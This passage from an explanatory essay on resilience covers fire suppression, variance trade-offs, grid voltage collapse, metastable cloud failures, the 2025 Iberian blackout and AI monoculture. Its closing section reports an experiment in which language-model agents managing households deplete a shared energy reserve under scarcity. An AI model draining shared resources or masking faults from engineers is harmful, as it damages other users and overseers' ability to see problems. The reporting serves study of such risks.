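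The bias can still weaken a forest. Plants and animals that depend on mild fire rarely get it, and fewer seeds survive a severe fire, so a different kind of vegetation is more likely to take over. Kreider and colleagues think their estimate may be too low because accumulated fuel would add to the effect in a real forest. In their simulation with maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires account for 91% of the burned area, which is fairly close to the actual figure of 98% in the United States.

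The argument about accumulating fuel does not hold everywhere. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, examined fire records since 1910 from nine Californian counties where shrubs dominate. If the argument held there, fires should have become fewer but larger. Instead, the number of fires rose overall, and average fire size fell in four counties and increased in none. In Los Angeles County, the average fire shrank from 827 hectares before 1951 to 360 afterwards.

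Old fuel did not explain the largest fires either. In the Santa Monica Mountains, shrubs only 11 to 20 years old made up 38% of what the largest fires burned. Autumn winds of more than 100 kilometres an hour drive most of the burning in these shrublands, and in such winds the age of the vegetation makes little difference. In *Historic fire regime in southern California shrublands*, Keeley and Fotheringham (2001) found no evidence that fire policy had created the pattern of huge wind-driven fires. *Fire suppression impacts on postfire recovery of Sierra Nevada chaparral shrublands* reports that shrubs unburned for more than a century burned no more severely than younger ones.

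Keeley and colleagues contrast the shrublands with the conifer forests of the western United States. In those forests, natural fires used to thin the trees without killing the whole stand, and decades of suppression let dangerous amounts of fuel build up. In the shrublands, a natural fire burns the entire stand, so suppression did not prevent any thinning. The greater danger to the shrubs is burning too often, which can let foreign grasses replace them. Suppression helps prevent that change, so in this case control keeps an ecosystem away from a threshold.

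The Californian records are also evidence against the claim by Kreider and colleagues that the suppression bias applies to every landscape. The largest 10% of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterwards, a small increase given how much more effective firefighting became. The comparison is imperfect because crews were already fighting fires before 1950.

Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, provides evidence that firefighting can work for at least a decade or two. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) built a model from fires between 1975 and 1988 and checked it against the next eleven years. They then applied it to the years 2000 to 2010, after fire brigades had begun to analyse how each fire would behave. About 43,000 hectares burned in those years, and more burned in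 all 100 simulations without suppression. Catalonia's windy north-east was the only area where the model could explain the observed fires without firefighting.

In 20-year simulations of Catalonia by Brotons and colleagues, strong suppression cut the burned area by up to 89%. It also reduced the share of burned area that came from fires larger than 500 hectares, from 82–85% to 68–73%. Kreider and colleagues found that suppression increased the share from large fires, but they measured the largest 1% of fires rather than fires above a fixed size. The Catalonia model lets fuel recover after a fire, but 20 years may be too short for the long-term harm from suppression to appear. A manager with a ten-year objective could therefore be right that putting out every fire best meets that objective, and still leave a worse problem to a successor.

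### Trading fast variation for slow variation

Ranchers in Africa made grazing more even but also lost a group of grasses, so that case cannot show whether reducing variation does harm when the mix of species stays the same. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, using models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each with a threshold. In each model, an imaginary manager reduced the fluctuations that occur over a few years by responding to recent conditions.

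The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus flows in from the land and from sewage, and some of it settles in the mud. Below a phosphorus load of 1.47 grams per square metre a year, the water stays clear. Above 1.84, the lake turns cloudy and fills with algae. At intermediate loads, phosphorus cycles between mud and water. The manager runs a sewage plant and slightly raises or lowers its discharge to cancel recent shocks. These adjustments reduced variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increased slower variation. The lake then left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it would have without the manager.

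Carpenter and colleagues ran the fishery model in two ways. In one, the manager smoothed the environmental shocks, which is rarely possible in practice. In the other, the manager adjusted the catch to keep it steady from year to year. In both, the population collapsed at lower fishing pressure than it did without smoothing. Steadying the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so smoothing was not the only cause of the earlier collapse in that version. The first version is a cleaner test of smoothing because the manager changed only the pattern of the shocks.

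In the rangeland model, the manager burned, cut or poisoned woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady. Without this control, grass declined gradually as cattle density rose, but with it, the grass collapsed at a lower density and woody plants took over. When the manager instead reduced slow swings in the amount of grass and accepted larger fast ones, grass stayed abundant at every cattle density in the simulation.

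Slow variation is more dangerous than fast variation because bad years come in runs. Suppose each year's shock to a lake or a herd has a standard deviation of 10 units. If the years are independent, the standard deviation is about 14 for the change from one year to the next and about 32 for the ten-year total. If each year's shock instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the last, the figure for the yearly change falls to about 6, which looks like better management, but the figure for the ten-year total rises to about 74. A system that recovers slowly has to absorb nearly all of that total, so it is more likely to cross its threshold.

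Engineers have an exact version of this trade-off for one class of systems. Let *S*(*ω*) be the factor by which a controller changes the effect of a disturbance that repeats at frequency *ω*. A value of 0.5 means that the controller halves the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Bode's integral, which the engineer Hendrik Bode derived, states that for a system that is stable without its controller,

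∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0.

Halving an effect contributes ln 0.5, or −0.69, and doubling it contributes +0.69. Every improvement at some frequencies therefore requires an equal deterioration at others, measured on this logarithmic scale. If the system would be unstable without control, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions. This is positive, so the deterioration must exceed the improvement.

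*Respect the Unstable*, by the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003), compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Stein argued that nearly all of this amplification has to fit below some limiting frequency, because physical equipment behaves as its model predicts only up to that point. Without the limit, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over very high frequencies that nobody would notice. Suppose a controller halves disturbances at frequencies from 0 to 1. If the limit is 2, it must double those between 1 and 2, on average. If the limit is 5, it can spread the amplification between 1 and 5, increasing disturbances there by only 19%. A controller that cuts disturbances between 0 and 1 to a tenth must multiply the rest by 10 under the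 lower limit and by 1.8 under the higher one.

Bode's integral holds for every controller that keeps the system stable, including an AI, but only under strict conditions. The system must have one input and one output, neither it nor the controller can respond to arbitrarily fast changes, and it must be linear, meaning that a disturbance twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Lakes, fisheries and rangelands with thresholds are not linear. A small shock dies away but a somewhat larger one pushes the system into a different state, so no single factor *S* describes the controller's effect on both. A stable linear system also has only one state to return to, so Bode's integral cannot predict a move to another.

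Carpenter and colleagues accept that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear ecosystems, but in their summary table they write that less variance at high frequencies "guarantees" more at low ones. Their models can't show that. A manager of another nonlinear system could perhaps reduce fast and slow variation together. The three models show that smoothing variation can bring a collapse closer when a threshold exists. Because all three were built with thresholds, they cannot show how often real systems behave this way.

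Smoothing also limits what managers can learn, and this drawback does not depend on Bode's integral. Managers learn how an ecosystem works by seeing it in different conditions, so they learn little from a steady one unless they disturb it on purpose. Variation tends to grow as a system nears a threshold, and a controller that cancels the variation can remove that warning.

### Tight control through several mechanisms

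Holling raised warm-blooded animals as a counterexample to his own argument. They show that tight control does not have to end in collapse if several overlapping mechanisms maintain it. He still concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" lowers the resilience of the part being controlled. "Inevitably" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from three broad groups of animals that differ in many other ways.

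The overlapping mechanisms are an example of *response diversity*, in which components do the same job but react differently to the same disturbance. Sweating cools an animal well in dry air and poorly in humid air, while moving into the shade works in both. Spare copies of one component do not give the same protection. If a town has two pumps on a river that runs too low one year in ten, both pumps fail together in that year. If the town replaces one pump with a deep well that also fails one year in ten, but for unrelated reasons, it loses both sources only once in a hundred years.

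Holling found the same arrangement in the budworm forests. About 35 bird species eat the larvae, which influences when outbreaks begin. Some species eat a modest number whether larvae are scarce or common, while others eat many but only within a narrow range of larval densities. As a group, the birds hunt well when larvae are plentiful but inefficiently when larvae are scarce and birds are plentiful, because the birds then compete. Holling compared them to an investor's portfolio, whose total stays fairly steady while individual holdings fluctuate. Spraying, by contrast, was a single mechanism, and its cost rose with the price of oil.

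Response diversity may depend on disturbance. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that suppressing variation can slow or prevent the development of response diversity. The African grasslands are consistent with this, because the hardy grasses needed heavy grazing to persist. If a manager installs several means of control but keeps conditions so steady that only one is ever used, the others may decay.

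Holling drew a further and more debatable lesson from warm-blooded animals. Their bodies run close to a lethal temperature, which gives them speed and stamina and lets them live where cold-blooded animals could not. Their body temperature varies little, but they can explore more varied surroundings. He saw the same principle in high-performance aircraft, which engineers design to fly at the edge of instability. Stein used such aircraft as a warning, citing the Swedish JAS-39 Gripen, which crashed on landing in 1989 during one of its first test flights. He held its control system partly responsible. A system that is unstable without its controller needs that controller to work all the time. Temperature control also evolved through the deaths of countless animals in which it failed, and the operator of a city's water supply cannot accept comparable losses.

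### How well the theory has held up

Holling based the pathology on cases he had studied in depth. They were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often tight control leads to collapse. Twenty years later, Cox found that researchers were using the theory without agreeing on its content. He combined Holling and Meffe's work with that of Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson, and presented the result as a diagram of separate causes and effects.

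Cox distinguishes four causal chains. In one, a central authority, confident experts and powerless local people make a technical fix likely. In another, the authority applies the same fix everywhere, including places it suits badly. In the third, which is closest to Holling and Meffe, a simplified objective leads to control, which reduces variety and then resilience. In the last, investment and dependence make the fix hard to abandon. Separating the chains is useful because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The German nesting boxes, for example, illustrate how a fix persists, but they provide little evidence about whether the forest became easier to destroy. Cox clarified the theory so that others could test it, but did not test it himself.

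He also raised a serious counterargument, that pursuing one goal can protect the rest of a system if the goal depends on it. American officials often manage land for one endangered species in the hope that its whole habitat will benefit. Protecting a forest owl, for example, requires keeping a forest, while a timber company can grow fast conifers for decades without woodpeckers. Whether a narrow objective does harm may therefore depend on what achieving it requires.

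Cox did not think that handing control to local people or private firms would solve the problem. Communities also treat symptoms, and a company that wants the most timber simplifies a forest much as a state does. Holling and Meffe themselves accepted that control over nature has brought people great benefits. For Cox, the practical question is how much control to use and what kind, which the theory does not yet answer.

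The theory also assumes that ecosystems have thresholds, which have been hard to find in general data. Ecologists have pooled 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the meta-analyses, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. If many ecosystems had crossed thresholds, the results should also have spread out at high pressure or split into two clusters. The results did not split into clusters in any of the meta-analyses. The spread changed significantly in eight, but the change looked like a new kind of response above a threshold in only three of those.

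This is evidence against most ecosystems shifting abruptly at a common level of pressure, but only weak evidence that thresholds are absent. When the same ecologists applied their tests to artificial data with thresholds built in, moderate random variation was enough to hide them. Pooling data can also hide thresholds that differ between ecosystems. If one lake turns cloudy at a phosphorus load of 1 and another at 3, the average cloudiness of many such lakes rises smoothly with the load. Other ecologists have objected that there is extensive evidence of sudden shifts in particular ecosystems, which a pooled analysis cannot overturn.

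Both sides agree that it is difficult to predict where a threshold lies in a specific case. A controller can therefore seldom expect to know its safety margin precisely, and if it runs a system up to an estimated threshold, that estimate may be badly wrong. Still, in experiments in Colombian fishing communities, knowing that a threshold might exist was enough to keep people harvesting a shared resource clear of it.

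## Whether the same mechanisms operate in power grids and computing networks

Ecologists usually find out where a threshold was after a lake or a fish stock has crossed it. Engineers can sometimes calculate a threshold beforehand because they know the equations of the equipment they built. Some of those equations allow two states under the same outside conditions, the feature Holling thought made ecological resilience matter.

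### Voltage collapse

Suppose a power station holds its end of a long line at voltage *E* and supplies a town at the other end. The line's reactance, *X*, measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. If the town draws power *P* at voltage *V*, then in the simplest case

*E*² = *V*² + (*XP*/*V*)².

The line can deliver at most *P*max = *E*²/(2*X*). For any smaller amount of power, two values of *V* solve the equation, and the gap between them is

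*E*√(1 − *P*/*P*max).

This is the formula for the safety margin of a fish stock under a fixed quota, with the station's voltage in place of the carrying capacity and the line's maximum power in place of the MSY. As with the quota, the last few units of power narrow the gap far more than the first few.

The lower voltage is a threshold only if the town's equipment draws more current when the voltage falls, as motor drives and many electronic power supplies do to keep getting the power they need. Below that voltage, extra current delivers less power, so the equipment draws still more current and the voltage collapses. Plain heaters take less power when the voltage falls, and a town with nothing else would have only one stable voltage. The same difference separated the fixed quota from the fixed share in fishing, because a fixed quota, like a motor drive, takes its full amount whatever the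 conditions.

Operators keep well away from this limit. A town drawing 96% of the maximum would receive only 80% of the station's voltage, and customers would notice. But operators can install equipment that raises the voltage at the town's end, and the voltage may then look normal even near the limit. A controller that monitored only the voltage could miss that the town was approaching the limit.

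### Cloud services that stay down after the cause has gone

Engineers of large computing services call a failure *metastable* if it continues after the event that triggered it has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for such failures, using examples from years of running services spread over many machines. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) quoted its observation that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable, and thought its list of such features was far from complete.

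Retrying is one of these features. A program that gets no answer from a server asks again, which usually works when the problem is brief. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Each client waits five seconds for an answer and then retries, up to five times. Requests wait in a queue with room for 150. The researchers, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), raised the rate to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then lowered it to five again. The server now had twice the capacity it needed, but it did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation. The numbers show why:

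1. During the surge, requests arrive faster than the server can handle them, and the queue fills up.
2. The server needs 15 seconds to work through a full queue of 150. By the time it reaches a request, the client has given up on it and sent a copy.
3. The server therefore spends its time on requests that nobody is waiting for.
4. After the surge, five new requests still arrive each second, and each can lead to five retries. The server can receive up to 30 requests a second, three times what it can handle, so the queue stays full and the new requests fail too.

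When Isaacs and colleagues limited the queue to 35 requests, the service recovered. A full queue of that length takes 3.5 seconds to clear, less than the five seconds that clients wait, so they get their answers in time. The longer queue had kept the server from recovering, even though it looked like slack.

The simulated server's queue can be either nearly empty or full of abandoned requests at the same load and capacity. This is a cleaner case of alternative stable states than Holling's crater lake, where the drainage had changed. Isaacs and colleagues also reproduced the failure on Amazon's infrastructure, using a dummy service that slept instead of working. They stress that service operators find such predictions of little practical use until a test on the real system confirms them.

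In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some were only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the cases in the survey. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. The outages in the survey most often lasted between four and ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

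Such failures therefore seem to be a small part of all incidents but a large part of the worst ones, at least at AWS. The survey can't give a reliable rate, because companies choose which incidents to publish and how much to say about them. There is even weaker evidence that the problem is growing. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated comments from people in the industry that these failures seemed to be getting more common, but it gives no count.

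Huang and colleagues, following Bronson and colleagues, explain that operators knowingly run services in a vulnerable condition because doing so is much more efficient. For example, a database might handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a fast memory that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, so the service may stay down even after the cache is working again.

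Huang and colleagues also showed that a service always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which a failure can multiply the work. In their simplest example, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Some interference cuts the capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400, so the service is still overloaded when its capacity returns to 1,000. If retries can at most double the load, this service would recover from any such shock as long as it normally received fewer than 500 requests a second. Allowing two retries per request lowers the safe load to a third of capacity, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. One database cluster in the survey was running at 10% to 30% of its capacity when a severe overload hit, and it recovered without help once the cause was gone.

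Leaving half or two-thirds of all servers idle would be expensive, but changing the rule for handling requests can give the same protection. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to parts that destabilise one another by stabilising themselves. For example, a client retries its requests to protect itself, and the retries overload the server. In their simulation, a surge can permanently bring down a server that is normally 86% busy. Handling first attempts before retries can prevent this failure at the same load.

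The 2026 analysis also covers failures that do not look like overload. On a large commercial gaming platform, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down after a shock. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a replacement for the program that managed these servers and proved that it would settle. Their proofs apply to the kinds of shock the designer specifies, so they establish robustness rather than resilience to every possible shock.

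### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. Voltage rose instead of falling as it would in a voltage collapse, but the process was also self-reinforcing.

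The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines supply more reactive power than they absorb, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows along them.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page investigation, reports that power and voltage on the grid twice began to oscillate in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules tied the reactive power these plants absorbed to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them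 to absorb more.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more in several regions within the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. In about 78 seconds the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts. By 12:33:24 Spain and Portugal were disconnected from the rest of the European grid. More than 50 million people lost power, some in Spain for up to 16 hours.

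Thin margins clearly contributed to the blackout. Most of Europe runs its main lines at no more than 420 kilovolts, but Spain sometimes allowed up to 435. Generators there had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so a grid at its permitted limit had a margin of five kilovolts or none before mass disconnection could begin. Thin margins don't fully explain the blackout, because the voltage had settled below 420 shortly before the cascade. Some plants had also set their protection to disconnect earlier than the rules allowed. The investigators' simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the blackout.

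Part of that reserve existed but could not be used quickly enough. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, had only about 58% of their capacity connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some of them off a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and had to switch each one back on by hand. A controller could have counted the unused reactors as slack even though operators could not have connected them within a minute.

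It is harder to say whether cost-cutting was to blame. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summary attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, but lists neither cost-cutting nor AI among them. MIT's energy policy centre comes closest to the ecologists' complaint, arguing that grid planning had traditionally focused on low long-term energy costs and sufficient supply, with little attention to technical security (MIT CEEPR, 2025). It criticises planning in general and does not identify a cost-saving decision that caused the blackout.

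The best candidate for such a decision is how many conventional power stations to schedule. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports the Spanish government's findings that Red Eléctrica, the national grid operator, had scheduled ten stations able to regulate voltage, and that the number finally connected was the lowest that year. According to Strategic Energy, one of the ten broke down the day before the blackout and nobody replaced it. Red Eléctrica pays for these stations outside the main electricity market, so each additional one costs money, but that doesn't show that it left out an eleventh to save money.

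Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the power stations. It said it had made its usual calculations, which assume every plant meets its legal obligations, and that some plants had not met theirs. ENTSO-E partly agrees, since some conventional generators did not meet the requirement to absorb the right amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time. They had little reason to do better, because Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty. A year later, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a British academic commentary, called the underperformance of plants hired to control voltage "perhaps critically" important.

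Red Eléctrica's assumption resembles the overestimated cod stock because in both cases the controller followed a rule that looked safe but left a smaller margin than its figures implied. An AI system that schedules power stations would have the same weakness if it assumed they would perform as promised. It could do better by learning from how each plant had actually behaved, but it would need good records. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* reports that investigators could not explain some of the early generator disconnections because fault records were missing.

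### Preventing small blackouts

In power grid models that Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman studied, preventing small blackouts can make large ones more likely, much as putting out every mild forest fire may leave fuel for a fierce one. Demand in the models grows slowly, which brings the lines closer to their limits, while blackouts prompt the utility to strengthen the lines that failed. If the utility suppresses small blackouts without adding capacity, it also prevents some of the upgrades they would have prompted.

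A town with ten power lines, each able to carry 10 megawatts, can illustrate this. The town uses 80 megawatts, so if one line fails, the other nine carry 8.9 each and nobody loses power. Demand grows by 2% a year. In the third year it passes 84 megawatts, and an old transformer begins to fail on hot days, blacking out one district. The company could review the whole network and add a line. If it only replaces the transformer, the complaints stop, but demand passes 90 megawatts in the sixth year, and from then on the loss of any single line overloads the other nine and blacks out the entire town.

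The danger in this example arises from how the company stopped the small blackouts, because a new line would have prevented both small and large ones. The danger also depends on the company learning only from blackouts. Real grid planners forecast demand and routinely check whether the network can survive the loss of any one component, so they should notice the problem years before the sixth summer. The theory applies best to weaknesses that these checks don't cover.

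Blackout statistics can mislead in the same way as fire statistics, because preventing small blackouts raises the share of damage caused by large ones. To show that preventing small blackouts did harm, researchers would have to find that large blackouts became more frequent or more severe.

After the Iberian blackout, the investigators recommended that operators examine every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation to find wrong settings before they contribute to a cascade. This lets operators learn from small failures without tolerating more of them. An AI controller that compensated for each disconnection would also need to report it, because otherwise engineers could lose the evidence they need.

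### Preparing for the expected shocks

Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed "highly optimised tolerance" in 1999 to explain why some engineered systems withstand common disturbances but suffer enormous losses from rare ones. In their account, the designer has limited resources for protection and puts them where they reduce the average loss most. This leaves little protection against unlikely shocks and none against those the designer did not imagine.

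Suppose a grid company has nine units of money to spend on protection against storms, which come in 64% of years, and a certain kind of voltage surge, which comes in 1%. Each shock causes a loss of $80 million divided by the number of units spent on protection against it. The expected yearly loss is lowest when spending is proportional to the square root of each probability. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.1, so the company would spend eight units on storms and one on surges.

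| Units for storms | Units for surges | Loss in a storm ($ million) | Loss in a surge ($ million) | Expected yearly loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 80 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 11.4 | 40 | 7.7 |

The eight-to-one split has the lowest expected loss, but a surge costs more than four times as much under it as under an even split. It is also sensitive to errors. If surges actually occur in 10% of years, its expected loss rises to $14.4 million, compared with $13.2 million for the even split.

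The Iberian defence plans are an example of protection against the wrong shock. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that cut off some customers when the grid's frequency dropped, which happens when generation falls short. The schemes worked as designed on 28 April but could not stop the collapse, because the cause was high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The investigators found that more inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning generators that steadies the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

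One objection to Carlson and Doyle is that optimisation does not have to produce this fragility. Moving one unit from storms to surges, as in the third row of the table, halves the loss in a surge and raises the expected yearly loss by only 7%. If surges actually come in 10% of years, this split has the lowest expected loss of the three, at $11.3 million. So a company that optimised with some extra weight on large losses would avoid most of the problem. The fragile design comes from minimising the average loss as if the probabilities were known exactly.

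Another objection is that rare, enormous failures do not prove that anyone optimised the system. In the models of Carreras, Dobson and Newman, they arise from growth and repair without anyone planning the whole grid. Neglect can also cause them. Some Spanish plants apparently never changed their voltage settings from the manufacturer's defaults to suit the grid's rules. More careful optimisation, with voltage control in the objective, would have made that grid safer.

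Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to be especially prone to this weakness. They argue that designers build AI systems to handle uncertainty that past data can represent, and that cascading failures often go beyond it. When no rule covers the conditions, such a system may fail to act, fall back on rigid routines or repeat what it did before. They support this with earlier literature, not an experiment. Repetition is a concern given the retry failures, because an AI agent that keeps repeating a failed request adds to a server's load just as any other client does.

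### Many operators with one model

A town with two pumps on the same river can lose both in the same drought. AI has a similar risk called "algorithmic monoculture", which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed in 2021. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm. When all the firms use the algorithm, they share its mistakes and can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than any single firm and no unusual shock occurs. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, because it would do worse if it alone went back to its own judgement.

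Shared mistakes are more serious in infrastructure that fails once the number of simultaneous errors passes a threshold. For example, 20 companies might each run part of a grid that can cope with serious errors by four of them on the same day but not by five. If each company errs independently on 2% of days, five or more will err together about once in 70 years. If they all adopted one AI model that erred on only 0.1% of days, but erred everywhere at once, each company would make 20 times fewer mistakes, but the grid would fail about every three years.

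This calculation exaggerates the contrast. Separate companies face the same weather and often use the same forecasts, so their errors are not independent. Companies with the same model would give it different local data, so it would not always err everywhere at once. With a shared model, an engineer who finds a fault in one place can correct it everywhere, but a bad update would also reach every company together. Buying from different suppliers would help only if their models behave differently. Two models trained on the same ten years of records could both be unprepared for a shock that did not occur in those years.

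Schön and colleagues note that a few leading models and data sets dominate AI, which gives some reason for concern, though they make the point only in passing and about environmental risk. This does not establish how many grid or cloud operators would entrust control to the same model.

A monoculture can arise without AI, as it did in the Iberian grid. The grid had many separate generators, but a large number of them reacted to high voltage in the same way, by disconnecting. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, according to data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. The grid had spare generators but lacked response diversity. If some of the wind and solar plants had absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, they would have counteracted the rise instead of adding to it.

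### Where the analogy fails

Infrastructure is much easier to restore than an ecosystem. The lines and power stations are still there after a blackout, whereas a drought in the African grasslands may remove the deep-rooted grasses and much of the soil. Spain's grid was fully restored at about four o'clock the morning after its blackout, but the northern cod took three decades to recover. Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *Network Resilience* (2020), a review of resilience research in many fields, that engineers design systems to recover and therefore usually define resilience as the speed of recovery. Their example is the Italian blackout of 2003, which stranded 30,000 train passengers and ended in most places after several hours.

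Recovery is not automatic, though. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from within failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone systems at generators and local network companies had also stopped working. A hospital or water company can suffer permanent harm in 16 hours without power, even if the grid itself does not.

Engineers also know more about their systems than ecologists know about theirs. A regulation specified the 435-kilovolt limit, and investigators could rerun the blackout in a simulation under other assumptions, which no one can do with the cod. But much of this knowledge is incomplete or out of date. Grid operators could not see most rooftop solar systems, and some generators' actual settings differed from the required ones. In a computing service, the number of retries is recorded in a file, but nobody may have worked out how it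 interacts with other services' settings.

A third difference is that power lines and databases do not evolve. Grasslands lost their hardy plants through natural selection, without anybody deciding it, but a database keeps its settings until someone changes them. Infrastructure can still drift if many people make separate changes, as when households install solar panels one by one. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, about 45% of triggers were either engineers' mistakes, such as faulty updates, or unnoticed software bugs. Yet people can also reverse a change once they understand it. The Iberian investigators recommended remedies that are all technically available, including automatic switching of shunt reactors and stricter voltage limits. They also found that the causes closely resembled those of a grid failure in south-east Europe in 2024, which suggests that people do not always learn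 from one failure in time to prevent the next.

Insurance can compensate the owner of a failed power station, but no comparable compensation exists for a lost species. However, insurance works best when losses are independent, and a failure that spreads through a whole network affects many policyholders at once. Insurance also pays for the damage without maintaining the power supply.

The most important difference is that engineers can sometimes remove a system's second stable state, which nobody can do for a lake. Holling accepted that a system designed to have only one stable state needs no measure of ecological resilience. A server with a short queue, or one that handles first attempts before retries, can come close to this for the overloads its designers considered.

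### When the lesson transfers

The ecologists' warning is relevant when a feedback loop can keep the system in a failed state at an ordinary load, which engineers can check for. In their 2025 model of computing services, Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that a metastable state requires a feedback loop. A loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue contains one and clears when the load drops. If an AI system packs overnight calculations onto fewer machines and no feedback loop can sustain a failure, a surge delays the results but does no lasting harm. Greater efficiency is then probably worth having, which fits the view of Galaz and colleagues that it can be desirable in engineered systems.

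Where a harmful loop exists, an AI controller becomes dangerous if its objective rewards moving towards the threshold and either omits the margin or counts margin that is not available. Spain's idle reactors and the promised performance of its power stations were counted as margin but were not available. A minimum margin helps only if someone measures the margin under realistic conditions and sets the minimum at the level the system needs, since the controller will tend to run down to that minimum.

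This matters more when a failure happens quickly and does more damage. Managers had years to save the cod and still cut catches too slowly, while Spain's operators had little more than a minute to act. A thin margin may be a reasonable saving if people can step in before the system reaches the threshold, or can restore service afterwards with little loss. Neither is true of a regional grid, where the risk is greatest if most controllers or generators would react to the same shock in the same way.

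## What AI systems did in experiments with shared resources and infrastructure control

An AI controller can deplete a resource for at least three reasons. Its objective may ignore the future, so there is no penalty for emptying a reserve today. Several controllers may share the reserve and fail to coordinate. Or the model may be too weak to predict the effects of its withdrawals. Depending on the cause, an engineer could rewrite the objective, give the controllers a way to agree on limits, or use a more capable model, but the wrong remedy would not protect the reserve. Several experiments help distinguish these causes, though nearly all of them used simple simulations.

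### Four agents and one energy reserve

The experiment closest to the fishery problem is about electricity. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in charge of four imaginary households. Each household has spare electricity by day and needs more at night. All four share a reserve that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full.

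The reserve regrows every day as a fish stock does in the Schaefer model, growing fastest when half full. Real batteries don't behave this way, but the rule gives the reserve a maximum sustainable yield. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and can cover 7.25 kWh from its own daytime surplus, which leaves a shortfall of 2.75 kWh, or 11 kWh for the group. Each household can draw the shortfall from the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buy expensive electricity from the grid.

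Each agent's written objective was to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted, limit grid purchases and switched-off demand, and keep useful charge in its own battery for later rounds. The objective did not include protecting the reserve or helping the other agents, though the instructions included a warning that heavy withdrawals would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you". The agents could see the reserve's level and its expected inflow, but they could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. They did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

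The researchers changed only the speed of regrowth and ran each condition ten times with each of three models. They measured the "reserve gap", the average fraction by which the reserve ended the night below half of its capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The last column was calculated from the experiment's equations, assuming that every household requests its whole shortfall every night.

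| Condition | Maximum regrowth (kWh a round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Whole shortfall every night (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.36 |
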